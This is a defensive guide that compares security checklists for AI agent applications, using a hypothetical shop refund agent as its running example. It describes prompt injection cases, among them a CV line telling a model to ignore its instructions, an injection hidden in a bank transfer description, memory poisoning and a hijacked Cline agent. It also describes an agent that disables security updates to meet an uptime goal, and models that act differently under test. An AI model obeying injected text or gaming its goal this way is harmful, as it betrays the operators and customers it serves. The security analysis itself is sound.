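# Security checklists for AI agent applications

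## What an agent application adds to a web application

An agent is a system in which a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and software carries them out, usually over many steps. Companies use agents for tasks such as answering customers and writing code. Most agent applications are also web applications. They run on servers, keep their data in databases and serve people who log in through a browser or a phone, so they have all the security problems of web applications. But while a programmer decides in advance how an ordinary web application handles each kind of request, the model in an agent application chooses what to do while the program runs, based on text that strangers may have partly written.

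A security checklist divides the protection of an application into controls that a developer can build and an auditor can verify one at a time. For web applications, five controls provide much of the protection. Input validation rejects or neutralises data that the program should not act on. Authentication, counted here with authorisation, establishes who is making a request and whether that person may have what they ask for. Logging records events, and backups keep copies of data so that it can be restored. Least privilege gives each account and program only the permissions its job requires. Each control relies on an assumption about how programs behave, usually one so safe that nobody writes it down. Agents break these assumptions, but applications that use them still need all five controls.

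### The agent loop

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. On a normal day, this refund agent handles 400 support tickets and issues 100 refunds, 90 of them below £50 and ten between £50 and £500, for a total of less than £9,500. It has four tools, which are functions that the shop's programmers wrote and the model may request: `read_ticket` fetches a complaint, `get_customer_record` fetches a customer's details and orders, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` sends a message.

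Around the model sits the harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, executes its requests and enforces limits. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, prefers this word because it stresses that the engineered system, and not the model alone, delivers the capability. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The refund agent would follow the same cycle:

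1. The harness assembles the context window, which is all the text the model can see at one step. Here that means the shop's instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the task of handling a particular ticket.
2. The model generates text from this input. The text is either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a tool call: a structured request that names a function and its parameters, such as `read_ticket` with a ticket number.
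3. The harness executes the tool call. The model has no access of its own to the database or the payment system; the harness reaches them with whatever credentials the shop has given it.
4. The harness appends the result to the context window and queries the model again.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the file, the harness runs it, and the file's contents go into the next prompt. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and Codex resends the whole conversation each time, so every prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Text that enters early therefore stays in the prompt until the task ends or the harness condenses the conversation to save space. When the refund agent composes a call to `issue_refund`, the prompt still contains the customer's complaint, along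 with the shop's refund rules.

The third step matters most for security, because the harness holds a proposed action that has not yet happened, and ordinary code can still refuse it. But the harness may not protect every tool. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers, which Codex reaches through the Model Context Protocol (a common protocol for finding and calling tools), are outside that sandbox and must enforce their own restrictions.

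### Instructions and data in one text

Input validation depends on a program being able to tell instructions from data. SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases, shows what happens when a program cannot, and how completely programmers can fix the fault. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives the example of a program that looks up an account balance by appending whatever the visitor typed to a query. A visitor can type `tom' or '1'='1`, which contains SQL, instead of a name. Since one always equals one, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns everybody's balance.

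A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the query with a question mark where the name belongs, and the program passes the name to the database separately. The database now searches for a user literally named `tom' or '1'='1` when the same visitor submits the form, and it finds nobody. The input can't change the query because the database never parses it as SQL.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and it resembles SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker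 has no access to the system but writes something that it will later process. He warns that the resemblance to SQL injection misleads experienced web developers into expecting an equivalent of the parameterised query. There is no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and that operation does not distinguish instructions from quoted text.

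*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a suitable grammar, which natural language lacks. Developers can mark the parts of a prompt. Codex, for example, gives each item a role that indicates how much weight the model should give its content, but weight is a matter of degree. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space, unless something enforces a separation between them. The theorem does not establish how rare successful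 attacks can become, and it does not apply to restrictions that code imposes outside the model.

David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be cured. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* uses the comparison to argue that SQL injection was solved by fixing the query structure rather than by recognising malicious queries. Both views lead to much the same practical advice. If the model cannot keep instructions separate from data, ordinary code around it has to limit what the model's output can cause.

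An agent can also be attacked through text in the application's own database. Web developers tend to trust that text and validate data only where it enters from outside. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on a bank's assistant. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and wrote an injection into the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description from the bank's records and placed it in the context window, where it could turn the assistant into a channel for phishing. This is a vendor's account of its own work, but the mechanism is easy to believe. Untrusted content means any text an outsider could have written or altered, whichever tool or database delivered it. For the refund agent, that includes the tickets and any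 field in a customer record that customers fill in themselves, such as a delivery note.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Authorisation assumes that a request expresses the wishes of whoever passes the check. Hardy (1988) gives the standard counterexample in *The Confused Deputy*, a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

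No component malfunctioned. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's. It could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is any program that has more authority than its requester and is induced to use that authority on the requester's behalf.

The refund agent fits the description closely. It holds the shop's authority to pay out money, and it takes requests from customers who lack that authority. A customer can be properly logged in, and the agent's account can be allowed to call `issue_refund`, without any code having checked whether the customer is owed the refund. Hardy could at least repair the compiler by redesigning how programs receive permissions. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and recommends that designers plan for the worst an attacker could do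 with direct access to the agent's tools.

Least privilege makes that outcome less severe, but it assumes that a program's purpose determines what the program will do with its permissions. In OWASP's example of an ordinary application, a login page only needs to read usernames and passwords, while a sign-up page needs to insert new rows. An engineer can work out both sets of permissions from the code. An agent's permissions have to cover every task it might legitimately perform, and the model may combine them in any order. The refund agent needs all four of its tools, but it could also use them to email one customer's record to another, or to issue 100 refunds of £500 in a day, a total of £50,000, with each payment within the usual range.

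### What logs and backups leave out

A conventional log records which account did what and when. An investigator who wants to know why can usually find out from the code, which will do the same thing again with the same input. With an agent, the investigator can't safely rely on either the log or the code. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Every entry in the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted account performed each action. The guidance also warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, so running the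 task again may not reproduce the decision.

Backups can only undo changes to data the organisation holds. Last night's copy can restore customer records that a faulty agent deleted, but it can't take back a refund paid to a fraudster or a customer's address emailed to a stranger. Restoring the database could even make things worse by erasing the shop's record of the refund. The remaining option is a compensating action, such as reversing a payment, which offsets the effect of an action that can't be erased.

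A backup of an assistant's long-term memory can also preserve an attack. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) construct a case in which a malicious web page uses a victim's logged-in browser to write a false payment address into that memory. Nothing visible happens until the victim asks for payment instructions, perhaps in an unrelated session much later. Backups taken in the meantime would contain the false address.

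### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage through its own mistakes, without an attacker, although most security writing about agents concentrates on text that attackers supply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that a model at the limits of its knowledge may fill the gap with something plausible. The refund agent might pay £450 to a customer who was owed £45. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, mentions a March 2026 press report that an in-house agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to people who were not authorised to see it, and does not mention an outside attacker in that incident.

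A model can also pursue its task by improper means. The guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. The agent satisfies the stated goal in a way its owners would have forbidden had they thought of it, even though it understood its instructions and nobody deceived it. Similarly, a refund agent told to close tickets quickly might approve refunds that are not due, because customers stop writing once they have been paid.

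The source of harm determines which checks can help. A filter for injected instructions would not stop the £450 refund, because the ticket contained none. A rule in the harness that compares each proposed refund with the price of the order would catch that error, and would work equally well if an attacker asked for the same sum.

### Why the conventional controls come first

Much of what an attacker gains through an agent comes from old faults in the software behind it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed eight classes of web attack, five documented in language-model applications and three constructed by analogy. They found that the vulnerability is usually in a component that already trusted its inputs too much, and the model gives the attacker a way to influence that component. In one documented case, a shop's public chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a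 database lookup, and no code checked whether the person asking owned the order. Order numbers were predictable and requests were not rate-limited, so an outsider could collect other customers' email and delivery addresses by asking for them. An ownership check inside the lookup function would have prevented this regardless of what the model requested.

They also built a test application, TicketOracle, whose assistant could fetch any web address, including administrative pages that only the server could reach, because no code checked the addresses. Susceptibility to the attacks varied substantially across seven models. Changing the model may therefore change how likely an attack is to succeed, but the vulnerability remains until someone fixes it in the application.

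A much larger example involved Meta's AI-assisted recovery system for Instagram accounts. Meta's letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), says the company discovered a vulnerability in the system on 31 May 2026. Attackers asked for a password reset and gave an email address that did not belong to the account, and the system sent the link there. They could then take over any account whose owner had not switched on two-factor authentication. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attacks began around 17 April and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that the true total may be smaller, because the rightful owners may have made some of the resets that Meta counted.

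Whittaker describes a chatbot that hackers tricked. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that the tool "worked properly" and that a bug in a separate code path failed to compare the address with the one on file. A company has reasons to prefer the second explanation, but both lead to the same repair. The application should check the address before sending a reset link, as any web developer of the past twenty years would recognise.

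The six agencies' guidance sets out this order of work. It treats AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems", open to many of the same threats as any other, and its Appendix A lists 18 cyber security prerequisites to meet before implementing an agent. Almost none of them are specific to language models. Ten concern design, including strong authentication, a sandboxed infrastructure with encryption and rate limiting, and integrity checks on messages. Four of these ten deal with privilege: minimum access for each role, entitlements limited to exact resources and times, credentials that expire when the job ends, and the immediate removal of elevated rights. The other eight concern development and range from supply-chain management and threat modelling to a tested plan for responding to incidents.

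Appendix A is an incomplete list of conventional controls, though, because none of its 18 items mentions backups or logging. The closest items require transparency in the architecture and monitoring of components for unusual behaviour. The body of the guidance covers logging at length and rollback more briefly, but a team that used only the appendix could complete every item without backing up its customer database.

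There is a plainer reason for the order as well. The additional checks for agents depend on the conventional ones. A daily refund limit per customer means little if the shop cannot establish which customer is writing, and a detailed record of tool calls is worth nothing if the agent's account can delete it. OWASP took a similar view when it modelled its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* on its existing standard for web applications. For the refund agent, the division of labour looks like this:

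| Conventional control | What it still does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Rejects a refund amount that is negative or not a number; keeps typed SQL from running in the customer database | An instruction in ordinary English inside a ticket or customer record |
| Authentication and authorisation | Establishes which customer opened the ticket and whether the agent's account may call `issue_refund` | Whether the proposed refund reflects the shop's wishes or those of whoever wrote the text |
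| Logging | Records the time, account and amount of every refund | Which text led the model to propose the refund |
| Backups | Restore customer and order records after deletion or corruption | Money already paid, emails already sent, and planted text that the copy preserves |
| Least privilege | Keeps the agent out of payroll and every other system its job does not require | Harmful use of the four permitted tools, such as emailing one customer's record to another |

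## The published checklists and how they differ

The shop with the refund agent can use checklists published by OWASP, national cyber security agencies and several companies. How much these lists differ is not clear from their titles. A month's work on one would produce evidence for an auditor, while a month on another would help the team understand the dangers but produce no evidence to show anyone.

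The published checklists fall into four kinds. A list of risks names what can go wrong, and a list of practices recommends what to do about it. Testable requirements are statements that an assessor can judge true or false of a particular application. A certification scheme adds an independent assessor and a certificate. The kinds overlap a little, since most lists of risks also suggest remedies.

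### Lists of risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications is probably the best known of these checklists. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the 2026 risks in order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. This is the third version of the list, which SC Media dates to 4 August 2026.

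It is also the first edition to base part of its ranking on recorded incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* that 6,639 incidents count for a quarter of the ranking and the consensus of practitioners for the rest. Excessive agency, giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth to third. Improper output handling, in which software uses the model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to last. Few prompt injection incidents have been reported, so it stayed first mainly because of expert judgement.

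A ranking across thousands of incidents is a poor guide to the risks of any single application. If the shop's harness pasted the model's text straight into a database query, improper output handling would be the shop's most urgent problem, whatever its rank.

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Some hardly concern the refund agent, which works alone and runs no code of its own, but others, such as tool misuse, describe its main dangers more directly than anything in the LLM list.

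Both lists are good material for threat modelling, in which a team works out who might attack an application and how. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend OWASP's material for this purpose. The lists also suggest remedies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes tiers of mitigation that a team can adopt gradually. But the lists' entries are risks rather than pass-or-fail requirements, so a supplier who says that a product "complies with the OWASP Top 10" has told the buyer almost nothing that an auditor could check.

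### Lists of practices

The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 is the broadest list of practices. It recommends 108 practices in four stages: 14 for designing agents, 34 for developing them, 23 for deploying them and 37 for operating them. Its appendix adds 18 conventional prerequisites. The design stage is mainly for developers, the development stage for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation stages for vendors and operators.

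The practices vary widely in how precisely they can be checked. One, refusing access to any agent or key missing from a trusted registry, is almost a test as written, because an assessor can present an unregistered key and see what happens. "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy" is sensible advice, but there is no obvious point at which it is complete. A typical team can't carry out some of the practices, such as generating synthetic attacks to train a model on, and neither can the shop, which rents its model from a provider and trains nothing.

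The Information Security Manual (ISM) is the Australian Signals Directorate's general catalogue of security controls for computer systems. The directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) adds 44 controls, seven of them about agents. These seven cover a unique identity for each agent, a register of agents, the register's contents, minimum tools and permissions, authorisation of tool calls, untrusted content, and logging. The update also strengthens an existing agent control on human approval, ISM-2113. The earlier version recommended flagging risky actions for approval and let each organisation define what was risky. The new version recommends requiring approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

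The ISM controls are narrower than most of the agencies' practices and easier to check. For example, ISM-2135 lists what the register should contain for each agent, so an assessor can check the register for missing columns. Other controls still need judgement, such as ISM-2159, which recommends logs detailed enough to support an investigation. Two investigators may disagree about how much detail that is.

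Two American organisations are also extending their general catalogues of security controls to agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use, and adapts it to particular kinds of system through "overlays", which select and adjust the relevant controls. A NIST concept paper of August 2025 proposed overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. This is only a plan, and a team can't claim to meet an overlay until NIST has published its controls. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, writes companion guides that explain how its CIS Controls apply to a given technology, and in 2025 it announced guides for agents and for the Model Context Protocol. Both projects suit organisations that already use the parent catalogue, but it is worth checking which documents are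 final before relying on them.

### Testable requirements

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is the main set of testable requirements. Version 1.0 came out on 24 June 2026 at a conference in Vienna, according to the security vendor Xygeni's account of the event, *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026). OWASP counts 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which range from training data to monitoring and include one on agents and another on the Model Context Protocol.

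Other sources give higher counts. Xygeni gives 514 requirements in 14 chapters, and *OWASP AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* (Manico, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk by the project's founder, gives more than 400. Pre-release copies had 14 chapters, so the higher counts probably describe drafts. Articles about the drafts cite requirement IDs that may since have changed. OWASP recommends including the version in every reference, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

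That requirement reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Every requirement opens with "Verify that". According to the preface in a pre-release copy of OWASP's AISVS, the standard excludes subjective or aspirational guidance so that testing, inspection or audit can settle whether an application conforms. An auditor at the shop would ask for the schedule and compare it with the dates on which the agent's credentials changed. But the requirement sets no maximum interval, so rotating them once every ten years would satisfy it. A testable requirement makes it likely that two assessors will reach the same verdict, but how much security that verdict represents depends on what the application is required to do.

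Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing AI and anything that processes personal data. The refund agent fits all three descriptions. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical systems and other high-value targets. OWASP thinks most production systems should aim for at least Level 2, but each organisation chooses its own level, so a claim to meet AISVS means little without a level and a version number. OWASP also suggests using the requirements in procurement, where they work well because a buyer can ask for the evidence behind a particular item.

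*The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a critique of the April 2026 draft, estimates that teams using a provider's model through an interface control perhaps a tenth of what the draft covers. The problem remains in the released standard, which still begins with a chapter on training data, which the shop has never seen. The critique advises asking the provider for evidence and treating a refusal as a decision about the supplier. The shop should record such items as the provider's responsibility and note the evidence or its absence, because marking them "not applicable" would hide a risk that still exists.

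The critique also objects that only Level 3 of the draft deals with models that behave differently when tested. It argues that if a model can recognise a test, every verification result is suspect. This doubt applies to tests of the model's own conduct, but not to a test of whether the harness blocks a £600 refund. Ordinary code makes that decision, so the result is the same whether or not the model recognises the test.

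### Certification schemes

A certificate is useful to people who can't inspect an application themselves, such as the customers of a company that sells agents. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company first published in 2025, is a certifiable standard written for agents. It covers privacy, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society as well as security. An independent auditor examines the controls, testers repeat the technical tests at least every quarter, and the certificate lasts a year. The company also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a commercial interest in selling certificates but also a reason to care whether certified agents cause losses.

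An organisation can also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the organisation's management processes. Beard, a consultant at the certification company LRQA, warns in the assessment *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents alone do not prove that controls work. A company could hold the certificate and still run an agent with no limit on refunds. With any certificate, a buyer should find out which agent, which version and which tools the auditor examined. If the shop gave its agent a fifth tool the week after an audit, the certificate would still describe the version with four tools.

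None of these documents is a law. Australian government policy expects federal agencies to apply the ISM, and a contract can make any of the documents binding on its parties. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a law, but it governs products and has little to do with how a company deploys an agent. Constantin notes that since 11 September 2026 the Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

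| Document | Kind | Date | Size | Main readers | Can an assessor test it? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risks | August 2026 | 10 risks | Developers and security teams | No | Voluntary |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks | December 2025 | 10 risks | Developers and security teams | No | Voluntary |
| Six-agency guidance | Practices | May 2026 | 108 practices, 18 prerequisites | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Some items | Voluntary |
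| ISM changes | Practices | September 2026 | 7 new controls on agents, 1 amended | Organisations that apply the ISM | Most items, with some judgement | Policy for Australian federal agencies; otherwise voluntary |
| AISVS 1.0 | Testable requirements | June 2026 | 191 requirements, 3 levels | Developers, architects, security engineers and auditors | Yes | Voluntary unless a contract names it |
| AIUC-1 | Certification scheme | First published 2025 | Six subject areas | Companies that sell or buy agents | Yes, by an independent auditor | Voluntary unless a contract names it |

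### Untrusted content in three texts

The differences are easiest to see in how the security documents handle prompt injection, which they all cover. The refund agent reads about 400 tickets from strangers every day, and any of them may contain an injected instruction. A team would build noticeably different defences depending on whether it followed the agencies' guidance, the ISM or AISVS.

The six agencies deal with this mainly under input management, which has three practices: validating and sanitising all inputs, adding prompt injection filters with semantic analysis, and checking that the system has interpreted the intent correctly before it acts. Following them, the shop would screen tickets before they reach the model. Code would strip out invisible characters, and a classifier would hold back tickets containing text that reads like an instruction to the agent. The agencies say only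 that such controls can "partially mitigate" the risks.

The filter protects less the more often an attacker can try. Suppose it catches 95% of injected tickets and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 20 differently worded tickets then has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. The three practices do not cover how the application should treat a ticket that passes the filter. A hurried team might assume such a ticket is safe and let the agent act on whatever it contains. The rest of the guidance recommends hard constraints on tools and human approval of high-impact actions, which would limit the damage, but it does not connect them to this problem.

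ISM-2158 recommends that agentic applications treat retrieved external content as untrusted throughout processing, delimit it clearly from system instructions, and validate and sanitise it like any other untrusted input. The content should "remain untrusted following such processing", and the application should prevent it from changing system instructions, security policies, access controls, tool permissions or approval requirements.

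Under this control, the shop would keep the filter but not let it clear anything. The harness would have to track where text came from. Microsoft (2026) describes one way to build this in FIDES, an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. FIDES gives each piece of content two labels, one for trusted or untrusted and one for public or private. The labels stay with the content through tool calls, and code checks them against a policy before a sensitive tool runs. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads bug reports from strangers, and the policy prevents an attacker from using the agent's tools for writing files and posting comments.

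Labels alone are not enough for the refund agent. Every refund begins with a customer's ticket, so every proposed refund would carry the untrusted label, and a rule that blocked untrusted proposals would block them all. The shop needs a policy check that limits refunds using facts the ticket can't alter, such as the price of the order and the refunds already paid on it.

Part of ISM-2158 is also impossible to guarantee. Code can stop a ticket from changing permissions or approval rules, because these sit outside the model. But no code can ensure that the model never follows the ticket over the shop's instructions, because the model reads both as one text. An assessor should therefore expect proof for the first part but only test results for the second. A team could also easily read "external content" as covering only web pages and incoming mail, and forget the delivery notes in the shop's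 own database.

AISVS addresses the same matter through checks. The April draft required teams to treat all external inputs as untrusted and to screen them with a detection ruleset or classifier. For the released version, Beard describes requirements to validate the structure of responses from Model Context Protocol tools and to screen those responses for indirect prompt injection before they enter the context window. A team following these requirements would build a filter much like the agencies' and would also have to show that it runs. One test would plant an instruction in a customer's delivery note, call `get_customer_record`, and confirm from the harness's records that the filter screened the text before it reached the model. An application fails the item if even one tool's results bypass the filter.

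A requirement that covers all external inputs gives an assessor a reason to ask about minor fields that are easy to overlook, such as a title. *The first real standard for AI security* recounts how the researcher Adnan Khan showed in February 2026 that the title of a bug report could hijack an agent belonging to Cline, an AI coding tool. The agent installed a malicious package, which gave an attacker a way to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

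The critique also points out that the draft requirement set no detection rate. A filter that caught one injection in ten would have met it as well as one that caught nine. A team should set its own detection rate and record how it measured it. It also needs a figure for false alarms. If the filter wrongly held 1% of honest tickets, the shop's staff would have about four extra to read each day, but at 20% they would have 80 and would soon want the filter switched off.

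The shop can combine the three by building the agencies' filter, testing it as AISVS requires, and following ISM-2158 in never treating a clean result as authorisation for anything.

### Whether agents need a standard of their own

The six agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as "a separate or standalone discipline". They see AI systems as IT systems like any other, and argue that AI risks are becoming hard to separate from other risks. An existing framework also provides long-established principles and a consistent way to assign responsibility. The ISM changes follow this approach, with the agent controls appearing in the same catalogue as new controls on backups and network encryption.

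Another argument against a separate standard is that it may be too early to write one. A draft guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications covers applications built on language models but leaves out agents, because the technology is changing too fast to settle on their particular threats and countermeasures. The ministry does introduce OWASP's work on agent threats in an appendix, so it evidently thinks readers need some guidance in the meantime.

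OWASP argues that a separate standard is needed because older ones were not designed for risks such as prompt injection, poisoned training data or agents that cannot distinguish an attacker's instructions from legitimate ones. Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, adds in the talk *OWASP AISVS* that traditional approaches often assume static, deterministic behaviour. These arguments are largely sound, since a conventional permission check would miss a confused deputy. The agencies also concede that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents.

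The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. AISVS leaves out session management, SQL injection and other general web security, and OWASP tells organisations to apply its web standard, ASVS, alongside it. The agencies have written a separate document about agents and recommend ASVS among their prerequisites. They do oppose a separate discipline with its own staff and risk register, and they are right to. If one team at the shop checks the agent against AISVS while another checks the website against ASVS, each may assume the other has confirmed that a customer owns the order being refunded. The specialised text is worth having, provided one person is responsible for the results of both checks.

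The large number of specialised texts is confusing. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had taken on another, the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcement while an agent runs. Some publishers are trying to reduce the confusion. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an initiative called MOSAIC, in which standards groups coordinate their work and use a shared taxonomy to link their terms and controls. This makes it easier to translate between lists, but users still have to decide which one to follow.

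### Whether to confine agents to low-risk tasks

The most restrictive advice in the six agencies' guidance is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies think that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, and that the relevant standards are immature. Until both improve, the agencies say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since eliminating a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

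One objection is that organisations have already gone further. The guidance opens with the observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. AISVS has a level for such systems, which suggests that some organisations are expected to build them. If a security team rejects every such use, people will probably stop telling it about new ones.

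*Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security vendor Sophos, takes its title from the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data from such an agent through indirect prompt injection. A related principle, the Agents Rule of Two, allows an agent at most two of three properties: processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. Sophos accepts that some valuable agents fit within such limits, but observes that practitioners want an agent to read their data, understand outside material and take action, which is the dangerous combination.

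The refund agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' tickets, opens customer records, and pays out money. On a strict reading of the agencies' advice, the shop should not run it, because customer records are sensitive even if the refunds are small. The shop could have the agent only draft refunds and emails for staff to send. That would remove the third property, but also most of the labour savings.

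A less drastic change would be to restrict what the agent can do alone. Ninety of the shop's 100 daily refunds are below £50. If code let the agent issue only those, up to 100 a day, and sent the rest to staff, the most the shop could lose in a day would fall from £50,000 to less than £5,000. The agencies' practices allow for something similar, since they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would rarely propose. But a cap on refunds wouldn't stop the agent from emailing a customer's address to a stranger. For that, the shop needs separate limits on which records the agent can open and whom it can write to.

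The agencies' advice is a sound default for an organisation that can't yet show that its agent's limits hold. Its weakness is that it leaves each organisation to define "low-risk". An organisation should judge the risk of a refund agent by the worst that the agent's tools and limits would permit, though most people would judge it by an ordinary day when nothing goes wrong. An organisation that has tested those limits and can accept the worst outcome has a reasonable case for going beyond the advice.

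### Choosing a base list and supplementing it

An organisation should start with whichever document a law, contract or government policy requires it to meet. If there is no such requirement, it should start with the list whose items an assessor can mark as failed. It should then check the lists of risks and add an item for each risk the starting document does not cover, worded so that an assessor can mark it as failed too.

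An Australian federal agency would therefore start with the ISM, and a company whose largest customer demands AIUC-1 would start with that. The shop has no such obligation, so it should start with AISVS 1.0 at Level 2 and use ASVS for the website and the functions behind the tools. If it were still deciding whether to build the agent, the six agencies' guidance would be better to read first, because it explains the dangers and prompts readers to consider alternatives.

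To find the gaps, the shop can use the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. A mapping shows only that a control is relevant to a vulnerability, so the shop still has to judge whether the control is strong enough. Even without the crosswalk, the shop can see that none of the 12 chapter titles in AISVS mentions backups or recovery. It should check the chapters for requirements on them and, if there are none, borrow from the ISM, whose September changes include a control on backups that nobody can modify or delete.

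Borrowed practices usually need rewriting. "Remain untrusted following such processing" is a principle, but the shop's auditor needs a test to run. The added item might read, "Verify that the harness refuses a refund larger than the price of the order, even when the ticket has passed the injection filter."

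## Deciding what the agent can reach and which checks it needs

A team can write a test like that only for actions it knows the agent can take, so its first job is to list everything the agent can read, change or send. The team can also use the list to decide where to focus its effort, because an agent that summarises public web pages needs very different checks from one that pays out money.

### Taking the inventory

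The team works through six steps:

1. List the tools: every function the harness will execute for the model, including functions on outside servers.
2. List the data stores those tools can reach, such as databases, folders and shared caches, even if no task uses them.
3. List the credentials that the harness and the tools hold, and what each one opens.
4. List the memory: anything the agent writes that it or another agent will read later, such as notes, summaries or a shared log.
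5. List the outside text: every field, file or page that a stranger could have written or altered.
6. Mark each tool as reading, writing, sending out or irreversible. A tool can have several marks.

The sixth step is harder than it looks because fetching a web page also sends out a request, and the web address in that request can carry data. An injected instruction could make an agent request a page on the attacker's site with a customer's postcode at the end of the address. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a tool that loads an image or just shows the user a link can leak data in the same way.

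For the refund agent, the marks look like this:

| Tool | Reads | Writes | Sends out | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Complaints from strangers | No | No | No |
| `get_customer_record` | Private data, with some fields that customers fill in | No | No | No |
| `issue_refund` | No | Payment records | Money | Often, once the recipient has withdrawn it |
| `send_email` | No | No | Any text, to any address | Yes |

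The agent has no long-term memory. The inventory should record that too, so that somebody notices if a later version adds one.

The Australian Signals Directorate supplies a template for recording the results. Under ISM-2135, an agent register lists each agent's unique identifier, owner, business purpose and identities. It also lists the accounts and credentials the agent relies on, and the tools, permissions and data stores available to it. The register has no fields for memory, outside text or the marks on each tool, so the shop should add a column for each. The owner should be someone with the authority to switch the agent off, such as the head of customer service.

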